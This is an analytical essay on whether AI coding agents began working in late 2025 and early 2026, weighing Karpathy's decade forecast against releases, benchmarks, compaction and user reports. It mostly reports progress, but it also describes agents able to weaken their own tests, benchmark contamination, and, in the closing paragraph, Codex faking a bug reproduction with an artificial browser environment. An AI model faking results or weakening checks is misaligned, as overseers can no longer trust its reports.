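# Did AI agents start working? Late 2025 and early 2026 measured against the "decade of agents" forecast

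## What did the decade forecast claim, and what would count against it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, pursues a goal by taking actions and reacting to their results. Technology companies spent much of 2025 promoting agents as digital workers, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it "the year of AI agents", according to *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025). In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had led the self-driving work at Tesla, said on a podcast that agents "just don't work" and that the problems would take about a decade to solve. Early in 2026 he said that agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. Whether his change of mind counts against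 the forecast depends on what the forecast claimed, which people interpreted in at least three ways.

### How an agent works

A language model only produces a likely continuation of a prompt, which it receives as tokens (fragments of words that it handles as numbers). It keeps nothing afterwards, so the software around a chatbot sends the whole conversation again at every turn, which makes the model appear to remember.

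To make an agent out of a model, a programmer adds a harness: software that gives the model tools and runs the loop. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, explains it with a weather lookup. The harness puts a description of the lookup function into the prompt. When the model's output contains a request for that function in the agreed format, the harness picks out the request, runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the job is done. After gathering 211 rival definitions on Twitter, Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on one short sentence: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.)

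A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, has tools for reading and editing files and running commands. It can write a program, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes harnesses as encoding assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and those assumptions become outdated as models improve. An agent can therefore get better because of the model, the harness or both.

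Everything an agent has in view during a session must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, calls it a "working memory", separate from the data that shaped the model in training. The guide gives a standard size of 200,000 tokens, with 1 million available for some models. When a session outgrows the window, the harness can replace older text with a summary, which is called compaction, and the model then works without whatever the summary left out. A colleague who learns how the billing system works on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, but an agent does only if a person or a piece of software wrote it down and puts it back into the prompt.

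### The October 2025 interview

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel began by asking Karpathy why he spoke of a decade of agents rather than a year. Karpathy answered that he was reacting to over-prediction in the industry. He had used the phrase before, and Wang's (2025) notes on his June talk to startup founders, *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, end with it.

Patel then asked what would take ten years. Karpathy's standard was an agent that is "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". He asked when Patel would rather give his staff's work to Claude or Codex, and said that Patel wouldn't at present, for four reasons. The models lacked intelligence. They were not multimodal enough, meaning that they handled images and other non-text material poorly. They could not do computer use, which is operating ordinary programs through the screen, mouse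 and keyboard. They also had no continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy had worked on an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse, and he now thought the attempt came far too early. A system that clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The agent needed an underlying language model, which did not yet exist. On continual learning, he said that people seem to distil the day's events into the brain itself during sleep, while models have no such phase and start every session from zero. In June, according to Wang's notes, he had compared models to a coworker with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new long-term memories.

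Karpathy said his ten-year estimate was intuition. He had about 15 years in the field, had watched many predictions fail, and judged the problems tractable but difficult: "it just feels like a decade to me". This is a thin basis for a number, and he didn't claim a stronger one. But the forecast is hard to criticize because he gave no model or dated milestones that could turn out wrong along the way.

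In the same conversation, Karpathy called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day. He also described himself as optimistic. He wrote afterwards, in a post that Roytburg quotes, that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

Karpathy defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. An intern cannot do that, and neither can most employees. Yet the interview applies the same ten-year forecast to both AGI and the hireable agent, which makes the forecast ambiguous. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a decade "seems like an eternity" for agents, while for full AGI it would be slow but less crazy. He suggested that Karpathy might not count anything short of AGI as an agent.

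### The march of nines

Karpathy took much of his caution from self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo gave Karpathy a faultless ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the problem was nearly solved, but in 2025 he still did not consider it finished. In his June talk, he joked that "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", meaning that one good run is enough for a demonstration, but customers need the product to work every time.

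Karpathy describes crossing that gap as a "march of nines". A system has one nine when it works 90% of the time, two at 99%, and three at 99.9%. He claims that each nine takes the same amount of work, although each removes only nine tenths of the remaining failures. In five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines.

The later nines matter most on long jobs. Suppose a task has 100 steps and every one must succeed. At 99% reliability per step, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90%. An agent that repairs its own mistakes will do better. Karpathy applies the rule wherever failure has serious consequences, and he includes production software because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. He exempts vibe coding, his term for letting a model write software from a plain-language request.

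Patel raised two objections. The first was that self-driving teams had to build perception and common sense from scratch, whereas language models already provide much of both. The second was that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed about cost but doubted the point about common sense, because the models were still fallible in too many ways.

Neither of them mentioned that the march of nines is a rule about how much work reliability takes, which doesn't determine how many years it takes. If laboratories put in far more people and computing power than Tesla did, or if agents take over part of the work, the same nines will arrive sooner. Agents could become dependable in three years, which would contradict the decade forecast but not the rule.

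### The nanochat complaint

Karpathy had also just had a poor experience with coding agents. In the week of the interview he released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train a small ChatGPT-style model for as little as $100, according to Willison (2025) in *nanochat*. Karpathy wrote nearly all of it by hand. In a post reported in Gizmodo's *Even the inventor of vibe coding says vibe coding can’t cut it*, he said he had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful". He guessed in the same post, which a user copied to the forum Hacker News, that the code was "too far off the data distribution", or too unlike the models' training data.

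Karpathy's example to Patel involved training a model on eight graphics processors at once. The processors have to synchronize their gradients, the numbers that determine how the model's weights should change. PyTorch, a standard library for this work, has a container that does this automatically, but Karpathy had deliberately written his own routine instead. The agents kept trying to use the container. They also added error handling he did not want and called outdated functions. He said he could clean all this up, but the result was "not net useful".

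The agents did help Karpathy with a report full of boilerplate and with rewriting the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, in Rust, a programming language he did not know well. He felt safe using them for the rewrite because he fully understood the existing Python version and had tests to check the new one against. The agents coped where their training data held plenty of similar code, but did less well on code that nobody had written before. Because AI research consists largely of such code, he gave this weakness as a reason for his longer timelines.

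Karpathy's project shows that agents failed in a particular way in October 2025, and he was well able to recognize the failure. But one project is weak evidence of how often other programmers met it. As thezvi remarked, Karpathy's standards are very high and his problems are unusually ill-suited to agents.

### Three readings of "a decade"

On the bluntest reading, the forecast claims that agents will be of little use until about 2035. Coacci (2025) came close to this in the headline of *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, a Fortune article, writing that agents would need a decade "before they even work". Karpathy's own phrase invites this reading, but his daily use of Claude and Codex contradicts it. A single year of evidence could refute it by showing that a sizeable group of people finish more work, or better work, with agents than without them. Sales figures and enthusiasm would not be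 enough, because people can pay for a tool and enjoy it without getting more done. A good demonstration would be even weaker evidence.

Holmes, in *A Reality Check on Agents*, took Karpathy to mean that AI would need at least ten years to automate entire jobs. On this reading, agents may be useful all along but reach the level of an employee or intern only around 2035. This reading fits the transcript best, and "the decade forecast" refers to it from here on. Evidence from 2026 can settle the forecast only if such agents actually arrive, but it can weaken the forecast if the gaps Karpathy named close much faster than a ten-year schedule implies. Because the date depends on the slowest gap to close, the forecast would still stand if computer use were solved within a year but continual learning took nine more.

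Better coding on its own is also weak evidence against the employee-level forecast. Karpathy called code the perfect first use for agents because it is text and programmers already have tools that show exactly what a change altered, whereas slides have no such tools. Hidden supervision can also make agents look more independent than they are. Karpathy suspected that driverless taxis still relied on human operators who had been moved out of sight, and an agent also relies on hidden human help when an engineer quietly repairs its mistakes. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who reviewed the newer evidence of acceleration point by point in 2026, found it less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggled with complex, real-world tasks.

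The mildest reading is that agents will need ten years of steady improvement. "We'll be working with these things for a decade", Karpathy said, and they would get better. Almost anything that happens in one year fits this reading, since both progress and remaining faults support it. Even a sudden jump would count little against it, because Karpathy expects more "seismic shifts" in the field. A long stall would count against it, and so would a lasting acceleration, because he reasons that the next ten years should bring roughly as much change as the last ten. thezvi thought this reasoning was the weakest part of the case, given how much money was flowing in and how much AI was already speeding up its own development.

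Karpathy and Willison disagreed partly because they defined "agent" differently. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he wrote about the interview. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) recognizes that Karpathy was using a more demanding definition. He agrees that human replacements that learn on the job were "definitely" not coming in 2025, but says that coding agents that were very good at running tools in a loop had already arrived. Both men could be right, so evidence that agents run tools well does not count against Karpathy, who relied on such agents himself. Willison's own objection to human-replacement agents is more fundamental than any of the four gaps. He had argued in September that software cannot take responsibility for a mistake as a person can. If a job requires accountability, making agents more capable will not meet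 that requirement.

### Six tests

Six things from the interview can be checked against what happened next. Intelligence doesn't have a separate test because it is part of all six.

- Delegation: do people hand over whole pieces of work, and are they better off for it? Partial delegation is what Karpathy predicted. In call centres he expected AI to take 80% of the volume while people handled the rest and supervised. Only delegation well beyond that, in work harder than a call centre's, counts against him.
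- Length of task: how long a job, measured in the time a skilled person would need, can an agent finish? This yardstick is more Patel's than Karpathy's, who was "almost tempted to reject the question entirely" when Patel proposed it. An intern's assignments do run to days or weeks, however, so an agent that manages only an hour's work fails the standard whatever else it can do.
- Dependability: how many nines do agents have on real work, and how quickly do they gain them? A success rate of 50% on very long tasks would be a remarkable achievement and still fall short of the first nine.
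- Memory: does an agent do a job better in its second month because of what happened in its first? Notes that the harness saves and reloads are a partial answer. Karpathy asked for experience that changes the model's weights.
- Computer use: can an agent get through ordinary office software that nobody has adapted for it? This also covers most of what Karpathy meant by multimodality, since a screen is an image.
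- Unfamiliar code: can an agent work inside a codebase that breaks with convention on purpose, and leave the unusual choices alone? Nanochat is the obvious place to look, as the code is public and the complaint is specific.

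## What was released from November 2025, and how did the new agents stay on task?

When Karpathy gave his interview in October 2025, the newest models behind Codex and Claude Code were a few weeks old. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 optimized for coding agents, on 15 September. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) dates Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29 September. Both companies already advertised long runs. OpenAI claimed more than 7 hours for GPT-5-Codex, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* claimed more than 30 hours for its model.

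Six more models followed in eleven weeks. On 19 November, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced a model meant for sessions too long for one context window. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) dates GPT-5.2 to 11 December, though some commentators count it among the November releases. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) announced OpenAI's version for Codex on 18 December. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, according to headlessmode's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, announced in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026).

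### What the launch scores measured

The companies mostly advertised these models with two coding benchmarks. One, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems, each taken from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a change. Hidden tests then check that the change resolves the issue and breaks nothing that worked before, and the model must pass all of them to get credit for the problem.

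Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Snorkel AI helped build, launched on 7 November 2025. It gives an agent a command line and a task, such as compiling code, training a model or setting up a server.

The table below shows each model's score, with an earlier model from the same company in brackets. Most of the figures come from the companies' announcements and Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5. The GPT-5-Codex scores are from Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*, and the Opus 4.6 scores are from Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.6 vs 4.5 Benchmarks (Explained)*.

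| Released | Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Sept 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | 74.5% (GPT-5: 72.8%) | – |
| 29 Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% (Opus 4.1: 74.5%) | 50.0% (Opus 4.1: 46.5%) |
| 19 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% (GPT-5.1-Codex: 73.7%) | 58.1% (GPT-5.1-Codex: 52.8%) |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% (Sonnet 4.5: 77.2%) | 59.3% (Sonnet 4.5: 50.0%) |
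| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 80.0% (GPT-5.1: 76.3%) | 62.2% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 58.1%) |
| 18 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | – | 64.0% (GPT-5.2: 62.2%) |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% (Opus 4.5: 80.9%) | 65.4% (Opus 4.5: 59.3%) |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 77.3% (GPT-5.2-Codex: 64.0%) |

Any threshold that agents crossed in November barely showed in SWE-bench Verified scores. Opus 4.5 failed 19.1% of the problems, compared with 22.8% for Sonnet 4.5, or about one-sixth fewer failures. Terminal-Bench scores rose more, especially in February. GPT-5.3-Codex gained 13 points over its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, but only rose from 56.4% to 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a similar but harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had begun to favour.

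Small gaps in the table mean little. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1-Codex at its "high" effort setting and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a new, higher one, so part of that gain came from letting the model think for longer. Opus 4.5's Terminal-Bench score fell from 59.3% to 57.8% when Anthropic halved its thinking budget. The two companies also used different harnesses. Tight memory limits on the test machines made results unreliable by up to 13% until Anthropic raised the limits.

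Neither benchmark distinguishes the best models well anymore. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers audited 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, one test called a function by a name the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on the answers. When prompted with hints, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some original fixes or problem statements.

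About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. By September 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to the software vendor Morph, so it passed at least 57 of them. It may have memorized some fixes and guessed the unstated requirements of other problems. Its 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI found much less contamination, is better evidence of progress since February.

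Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not last much longer. Vals AI marks the test as saturated in *Terminal-Bench 2.0* and no longer runs it on new models. The last leader, in June 2026, was GPT-5.5 with 73.2%. The replacement, Terminal-Bench 3.0, started with 74 harder tasks, and the best models completed about 34% of them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 then dropped further tasks that had become too easy and reset the time and memory limits.

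### Training on work that a computer can check

Willison has a simple explanation for the improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic, Willison says, spent most of 2025 applying reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards to code, and in November the results became apparent. The method trains a model on tasks whose results a computer can check automatically, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The training software gives the model a task, such as a project with a bug, and a harness to work in.
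2. The model attempts the task. It reads files, edits code and runs commands until it stops.
3. The software runs tests on the result and assigns a reward, say 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely and those made in failed attempts less likely.

In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times and the software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. These numbers set the direction and size of the adjustment. If all eight fail, every attempt scores exactly the average and the model learns nothing, a problem Karpathy's early web agent also had.

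Training can teach persistence without rewarding it separately. An agent that runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again has more chances to succeed than one that stops after a single edit. Successful attempts therefore contain a disproportionate amount of checking and retrying, and training makes both more common.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5-Codex fits this. The company trained the model on real engineering tasks, including whole projects, debugging and large reorganizations of code, and taught it to check its work by running commands. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5 on requests from its own employees. On the tenth of requests that needed the least output, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. On the tenth that needed the most, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing.

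It is unclear how much of November's improvement came from this training. Willison offers no measurement, and OpenAI's announcements list the kinds of training task without describing the rewards. The method is also limited because the reward covers only what the tests check. The error handling that Karpathy did not want in nanochat would pass most tests, so this kind of training does little to discourage it. Where no automatic check exists, as with much office work, the method has nothing to reward. It would be expected to produce rapid gains in coding, but those gains don't show that other work will improve at the same speed.

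### How compaction works

An agent that keeps trying will eventually fill its context window, and compaction then lets it go on:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the session and steps in when the total nears a limit.
2. The model writes a summary of the goal, the work so far, the decisions it made and what remains to be done.
3. The harness opens a fresh window that starts from the summary in place of the full history.
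4. The model carries on from there until the new window fills, and the cycle repeats.

OpenAI had already listed the technique among the features of the Codex command-line program in September. But in November it called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max its first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) describes that training, but we can infer what it should change.

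When only the harness handles compaction, the model writing the summary has learned to summarize text in general, but its training never connected a good summary with a job that succeeded three windows later. The model then has to work from a summary of events no longer in its context, which is also unlike most of its training. If the training attempts themselves span several windows, the reward comes after the compactions, so training makes the model more likely to write summaries that keep what it needs to pass the tests. The model also practices resuming work from its own notes, for example by reopening a file to check a detail.

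Anthropic released its version for developers with Opus 4.6 and lets them set the limit themselves. It presented this as a platform feature and did not say whether the model had special training for it.

### What a summary loses, and how files help

Any summary leaves things out, so an early instruction can be lost as an agent repeatedly summarizes its work. Suppose Karpathy had told an agent at the start of a long job to leave his hand-written gradient routine alone, and suppose each compaction had a 95% chance of keeping that instruction (the numbers here are invented for illustration). The chance that the instruction remained after 30 compactions would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If training raised the chance per compaction to 99%, the chance after 30 would be about 74%.

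Real summaries are less random than this. They nearly always keep the main goal of a job, but they are much more likely to drop a restriction that has not mattered for hours. When that happens, agents return to the conventional solution, as they did with nanochat.

A larger window helps because the agent compacts less often. Opus 4.6 can take 1 million tokens, where the usual limit was 200,000, so the job in the example would need about 6 compactions. The instruction would then survive the whole job 74% of the time, even if its chance of surviving each compaction were only 0.95. This only works if the model can still find one line among a million tokens, which earlier models often could not do. One version of a retrieval test hides eight near-identical requests in 1 million tokens of text and asks for the answer to a particular one. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 76% on it and Sonnet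 4.5 scored 18.5%.

Files on disk can also keep an agent on task, because compaction doesn't change them. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Derrick Choi (2026) describes a run of about 25 hours at OpenAI that used four files. Choi wrote the goals and hard constraints in the first. The second divided the work into milestones, each with commands to check it, and the third contained instructions for how to proceed. The agent recorded its progress and the reasons for its decisions in the fourth. At each milestone, it ran the checks and had to repair any failure before going on.

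In the example, an instruction that exists only in the summaries is permanently lost once one summary omits it. If the instruction is in a file that the agent rereads in each new window with probability 0.95, the agent has a 95% chance of having it in the 31st window, because one omission no longer affects later windows. A test that fails whenever somebody replaces the gradient routine is safer still, because the agent will encounter the failure even if its context no longer includes why the routine matters.

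The arrangement is only as good as what people put into it. A file can contain a mistake, and no test protects a requirement that nobody thought of. An agent with permission to edit everything can also edit the file or weaken the test. Choi calls the run an experiment and the product not ready for real use, but credits the files with keeping the agent on course. In Choi's setup, then, a person had thought carefully about the specification and the checks before the agent worked alone. That is more preparation than most interns get. (Notes that carry over from one job to the next raise the separate question of lasting memory.)

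### Plans, subagents and effort

The companies built parts of this routine into their products. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code's planning mode began asking the user questions before writing a plan file that the user could edit, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. Codex also gained a planning mode. By reviewing a plan, the user can correct misunderstandings before the agent spends hours acting on them.

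Subagents save space in the lead agent's context window. The lead agent gives part of the job to another copy of a model, which has its own window. That copy may read fifty files to find one fact, but it returns only the fact, which takes up little of the lead agent's window. However, the lead agent has to rely on a report without seeing how it was produced. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code gained teams of agents that work in parallel. When it released the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic introduced sessions that run hundreds of subagents.

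Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it acts. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort, it beat that score by 4.3 percentage points with 48% fewer. An agent that uses fewer tokens per step can also work for longer before its context window fills.

### Was it the models or the harnesses?

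Separating the effect of the model from that of the harness requires changing one while holding the other fixed. The most useful figures are in Wizwand's *Command-line Interface Tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a February 2026 compilation that pairs several models with four harness setups. Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's own harness, appears twice, once for each format in which the model can write its commands. Qwen Code is a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba.

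| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gain from newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 (JSON) | 51.7% | 57.3% | 5.6 points |
| Terminus 2 (XML) | 51.7% | 58.4% | 6.7 points |
| Claude Code | 41.6% | 53.9% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen Code | 37.1% | 51.7% | 14.6 points |

Opus 4.5, the newer model, scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 in every harness, by about 10 points on average. The harness mattered about as much. Sonnet 4.5 scored 14.6 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, and its best score equalled Opus 4.5's worst. Opus 4.5's scores varied by only 6.7 points, so it seems to have depended less on the software around it. Surprisingly, Claude Code was not the best harness for either model.

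These figures are noisy, and a gap of a few points could be luck. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and each score in the table equals a whole number of tasks out of 89, which suggests that each task was attempted only once. But Anthropic's own comparison used far more attempts and found that the model made a similar difference. With Terminus 2 as the harness, Opus 4.5 scored 59.3% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.0%.

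By mid-2026, the choice of harness made less difference to the leading models' scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a gap barely larger than the margin of error.

Anthropic tested subagents on hard web searches, and good delegation again needed both the subagent tool and a lead model able to use it. Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% alone and 87.0% with subagents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. With Sonnet 4.5 as the subagent, the score was 66.5% when Sonnet 4.5 was also the lead model and 85.4% when Opus 4.5 was the lead.

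A better model can also make parts of a harness unnecessary. The chief executive of Triple Whale, a data company, said in an OpenAI product announcement that GPT-5.2 had let the company replace a fragile system of several agents with one agent and more than 20 tools. A customer testimonial deserves limited weight, but this one fits Anthropic's observation that harnesses are built on assumptions about what models can't do.

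The order of events suggests that the models were the main cause of the change in November. Codex already had compaction and a to-do list in September, and Anthropic already offered developers its tools for memory and for coordinating subagents. Karpathy could have used most of these features on nanochat. The November releases were mainly models that used them better, along with smaller changes such as the new planning mode.

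The model and the harness are also hard to separate, because the companies develop them together. OpenAI built GPT-5-Codex specifically for Codex, and its engineers later adapted the harness to GPT-5.3-Codex. A model trained with one set of tools may do badly with another. In Wizwand's table, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scores 49.4% in one version of Terminus 2 and 9% in Claude Code.

A decisive experiment would run September's models in February's harnesses, and February's models in September's, on jobs long enough to need many compactions. None of these comparisons does that. Each SWE-bench problem is a single fix, and the Terminal-Bench scores don't separate tasks that needed compaction from those that didn't. There is good evidence that models and harnesses both contributed on short coding tasks. For day-long work, the case for compaction and plan files rests mostly on how they operate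 and on a few runs the companies chose to publish.

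## What did users report, and how far did use grow?

Programmers who tried the new models described a much bigger change than the benchmark scores suggest. Opus 4.5 failed only about one-sixth fewer SWE-bench problems than its predecessor, yet within weeks of its release some very experienced programmers had almost stopped writing code by hand. Karpathy, who had recently made the case against agents, became the best known of them.

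### Karpathy's reports from December to April

On 26 December 2025 Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", according to Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026). He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the agents, tools and other features that had appeared over roughly the past year, and he blamed his failure to do so on a lack of skill. He had not yet achieved this gain, and he attributed the potential for it to a year of new tools rather than a single new model.

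On 26 January 2026, Karpathy wrote that in November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete and 20% with agents. In December he did 80% with agents and 20% as "edits+touchups", as quoted in *Karpathy's Claude Code Field Notes*. These rough estimates describe how he produced code, not how much he got done. According to The Decoder, he said the main effect was that he could take on more, including projects that had not been worth the effort before and code he had not known how to write.

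The January post also listed many faults, which a commenter copied into the Hacker News discussion that bigwheels (2026) started. The agents had mostly stopped making syntax errors. Instead, they made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and didn't ask for clarification. They would write 1,000 convoluted lines, then cut them to 100 as soon as Karpathy suggested a simpler approach. They sometimes changed or removed code unrelated to the task, and written instructions did not fix this. Karpathy advised people who cared about the code to "watch them like a hawk".

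Karpathy had already seen some of these faults while building nanochat. In October, he called agents "net unhelpful" for that work because they added things he didn't want and interfered with his design choices. In January, he still saw both problems but called the agents a "net huge improvement".

Karpathy made his strongest claim on 25 February, writing that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Willison (2026) quoted the post the next day, including Karpathy's warning that the claim came with "a number of asterisks". Karpathy attributed the change to higher quality, better coherence over long tasks and more tenacity. His example, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a dashboard for analysing video. He described the job in English, and the agent finished it in 30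 minutes, solving the problems it met along the way. He said the same job would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

This before-and-after contrast is sharper than his other statements support. In October he was using Claude and Codex every day and calling them extremely impressive. In April he again described the 2025 tools as helpful and "very good at chunks of code", though he sometimes had to correct them. In the February sentence, he was probably describing how far he now trusted agents to work alone.

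Karpathy gave his fullest account on 20 April, at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia (Sequoia Capital, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). His *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026) includes a transcript that a language model tidied up, so the wording may not be exactly his. He said that in December the chunks of code "just came out fine". He asked for more, they still came out fine, and eventually he could not remember when he had last corrected one. He also said, "I was on a break, so I had more time", which matters for explaining the change.

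### What Karpathy took back

For coding, Karpathy took back his claim that agents "just don't work". He stood by it as a description of October, writing that they "didn't work before December". The Decoder's description of him as "completely reversing course" therefore goes too far. He had also measured agents in October against an employee or intern, while his posts from December to February are about writing software.

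The April talk comes closer to the October standard, because in it he said that "right now the agents are like interns". He was answering a question about which human skills were becoming more valuable, and he named judgement, taste and oversight. In his description, the agent remembers the details of programming libraries, and a person has to make sure that the whole system makes sense. The quote is therefore weaker evidence that the forecast came true more than nine years early than it sounds on its own.

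Karpathy illustrated this with MenuGen, a web app he had built that turns a photo of a menu into pictures of the dishes. Users log in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe, a payment service. His agent tried to match purchases to accounts by email address, so a customer who used different addresses for Google and Stripe could pay and receive nothing. The code was plausible and would have worked for many customers, but a person had to recognize that the app needed a permanent ID for each user.

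Two of the October complaints also came up again in the talk. Karpathy had repeatedly asked models to simplify microGPT, his minimal program for training a language model, and said "they can't do it". This resembles the nanochat problem, where models also did badly at code with an unusual style. The hard part of MenuGen had been getting it online, which meant configuring one service after another. He wanted companies to rebuild such services so that agents could operate them directly, which would avoid the computer-use gap without closing it. He did not claim that agents had gained lasting memory, and he gave no new date for an agent that could do an employee's job.

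Karpathy made all these statements before he joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). Anything he has said about Claude since then, he has said as an Anthropic employee.

### Other programmers' experience

Many others noticed a change at about the same time. Willison (2026) wrote on 4 January that the latest models felt like an inflection point, where an incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and makes much harder problems solvable. In May, Willison wrote that coding agents had gone "from often-work to mostly-work", so people could use them every day without spending most of their time fixing stupid mistakes.

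In *November Inflection* (2026), Martin Fowler, a widely read author on software design, also dates the change to November and gives most of the credit to Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code. He quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming.

Max Woolf's account is more interesting because he started as a sceptic. In excerpts collected by Willison (2026), Woolf says he tried to break the new models with complex jobs that would have taken him months, but to his frustration, "Opus and Codex keep doing them correctly". He began with simple programs that collected data about YouTube videos and worked up to rewriting scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, in Rust. He calls Opus 4.5 an order of magnitude better than models released months before.

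The benchmarks show nothing close to a tenfold improvement, though they contain few jobs as long as Woolf's and so could be compatible with his report. But scikit-learn is a favourable choice of project because the existing library gives an agent a detailed specification and something to check its answers against. Willison had a similar advantage when he used GPT-5.2 to port an HTML parser from Python to JavaScript in four and a half hours, because a comprehensive set of tests for such parsers already existed. Karpathy had found even October's agents useful for this kind of work when he had them rewrite his tokenizer in Rust.

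The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, tried to put a price on the change in a New York Times article that Willison also excerpts. Ford converted a large, awkward data set for a friend, a job for which he would once have charged $350,000. That price would have covered two engineers, a designer, a product manager and several months of work. The figure reflects what the labour used to cost, and it overstates the value of the result if the friend would never have paid close to that much. Ford says the websites and apps agents make "may be flawed, but credible".

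Not everyone experienced a sudden change. By June 2025 Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, was already using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off", as he recalls in *A Year Of Vibes* (2025). He compared himself then to an engineering lead with a virtual intern, ten months before Karpathy said that agents were like interns. On Hacker News, a user called shawabawa3 described moving gradually from copying code out of ChatGPT to hardly writing any by hand. Another, Macha, found agents really worth using only in early 2026, after two years of hearing that they had just become good. Macha also now had to review code that colleagues had generated from a list of requirements and submitted without much understanding of it.

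Dan Luu, a heavy user and harsh critic of agents, describes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* how he asked Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named several changes that could not have been responsible, then named a plausible one and produced a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce this by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. Luu says that agents do things that would get a person fired on the spot, and that he responded by using them more.

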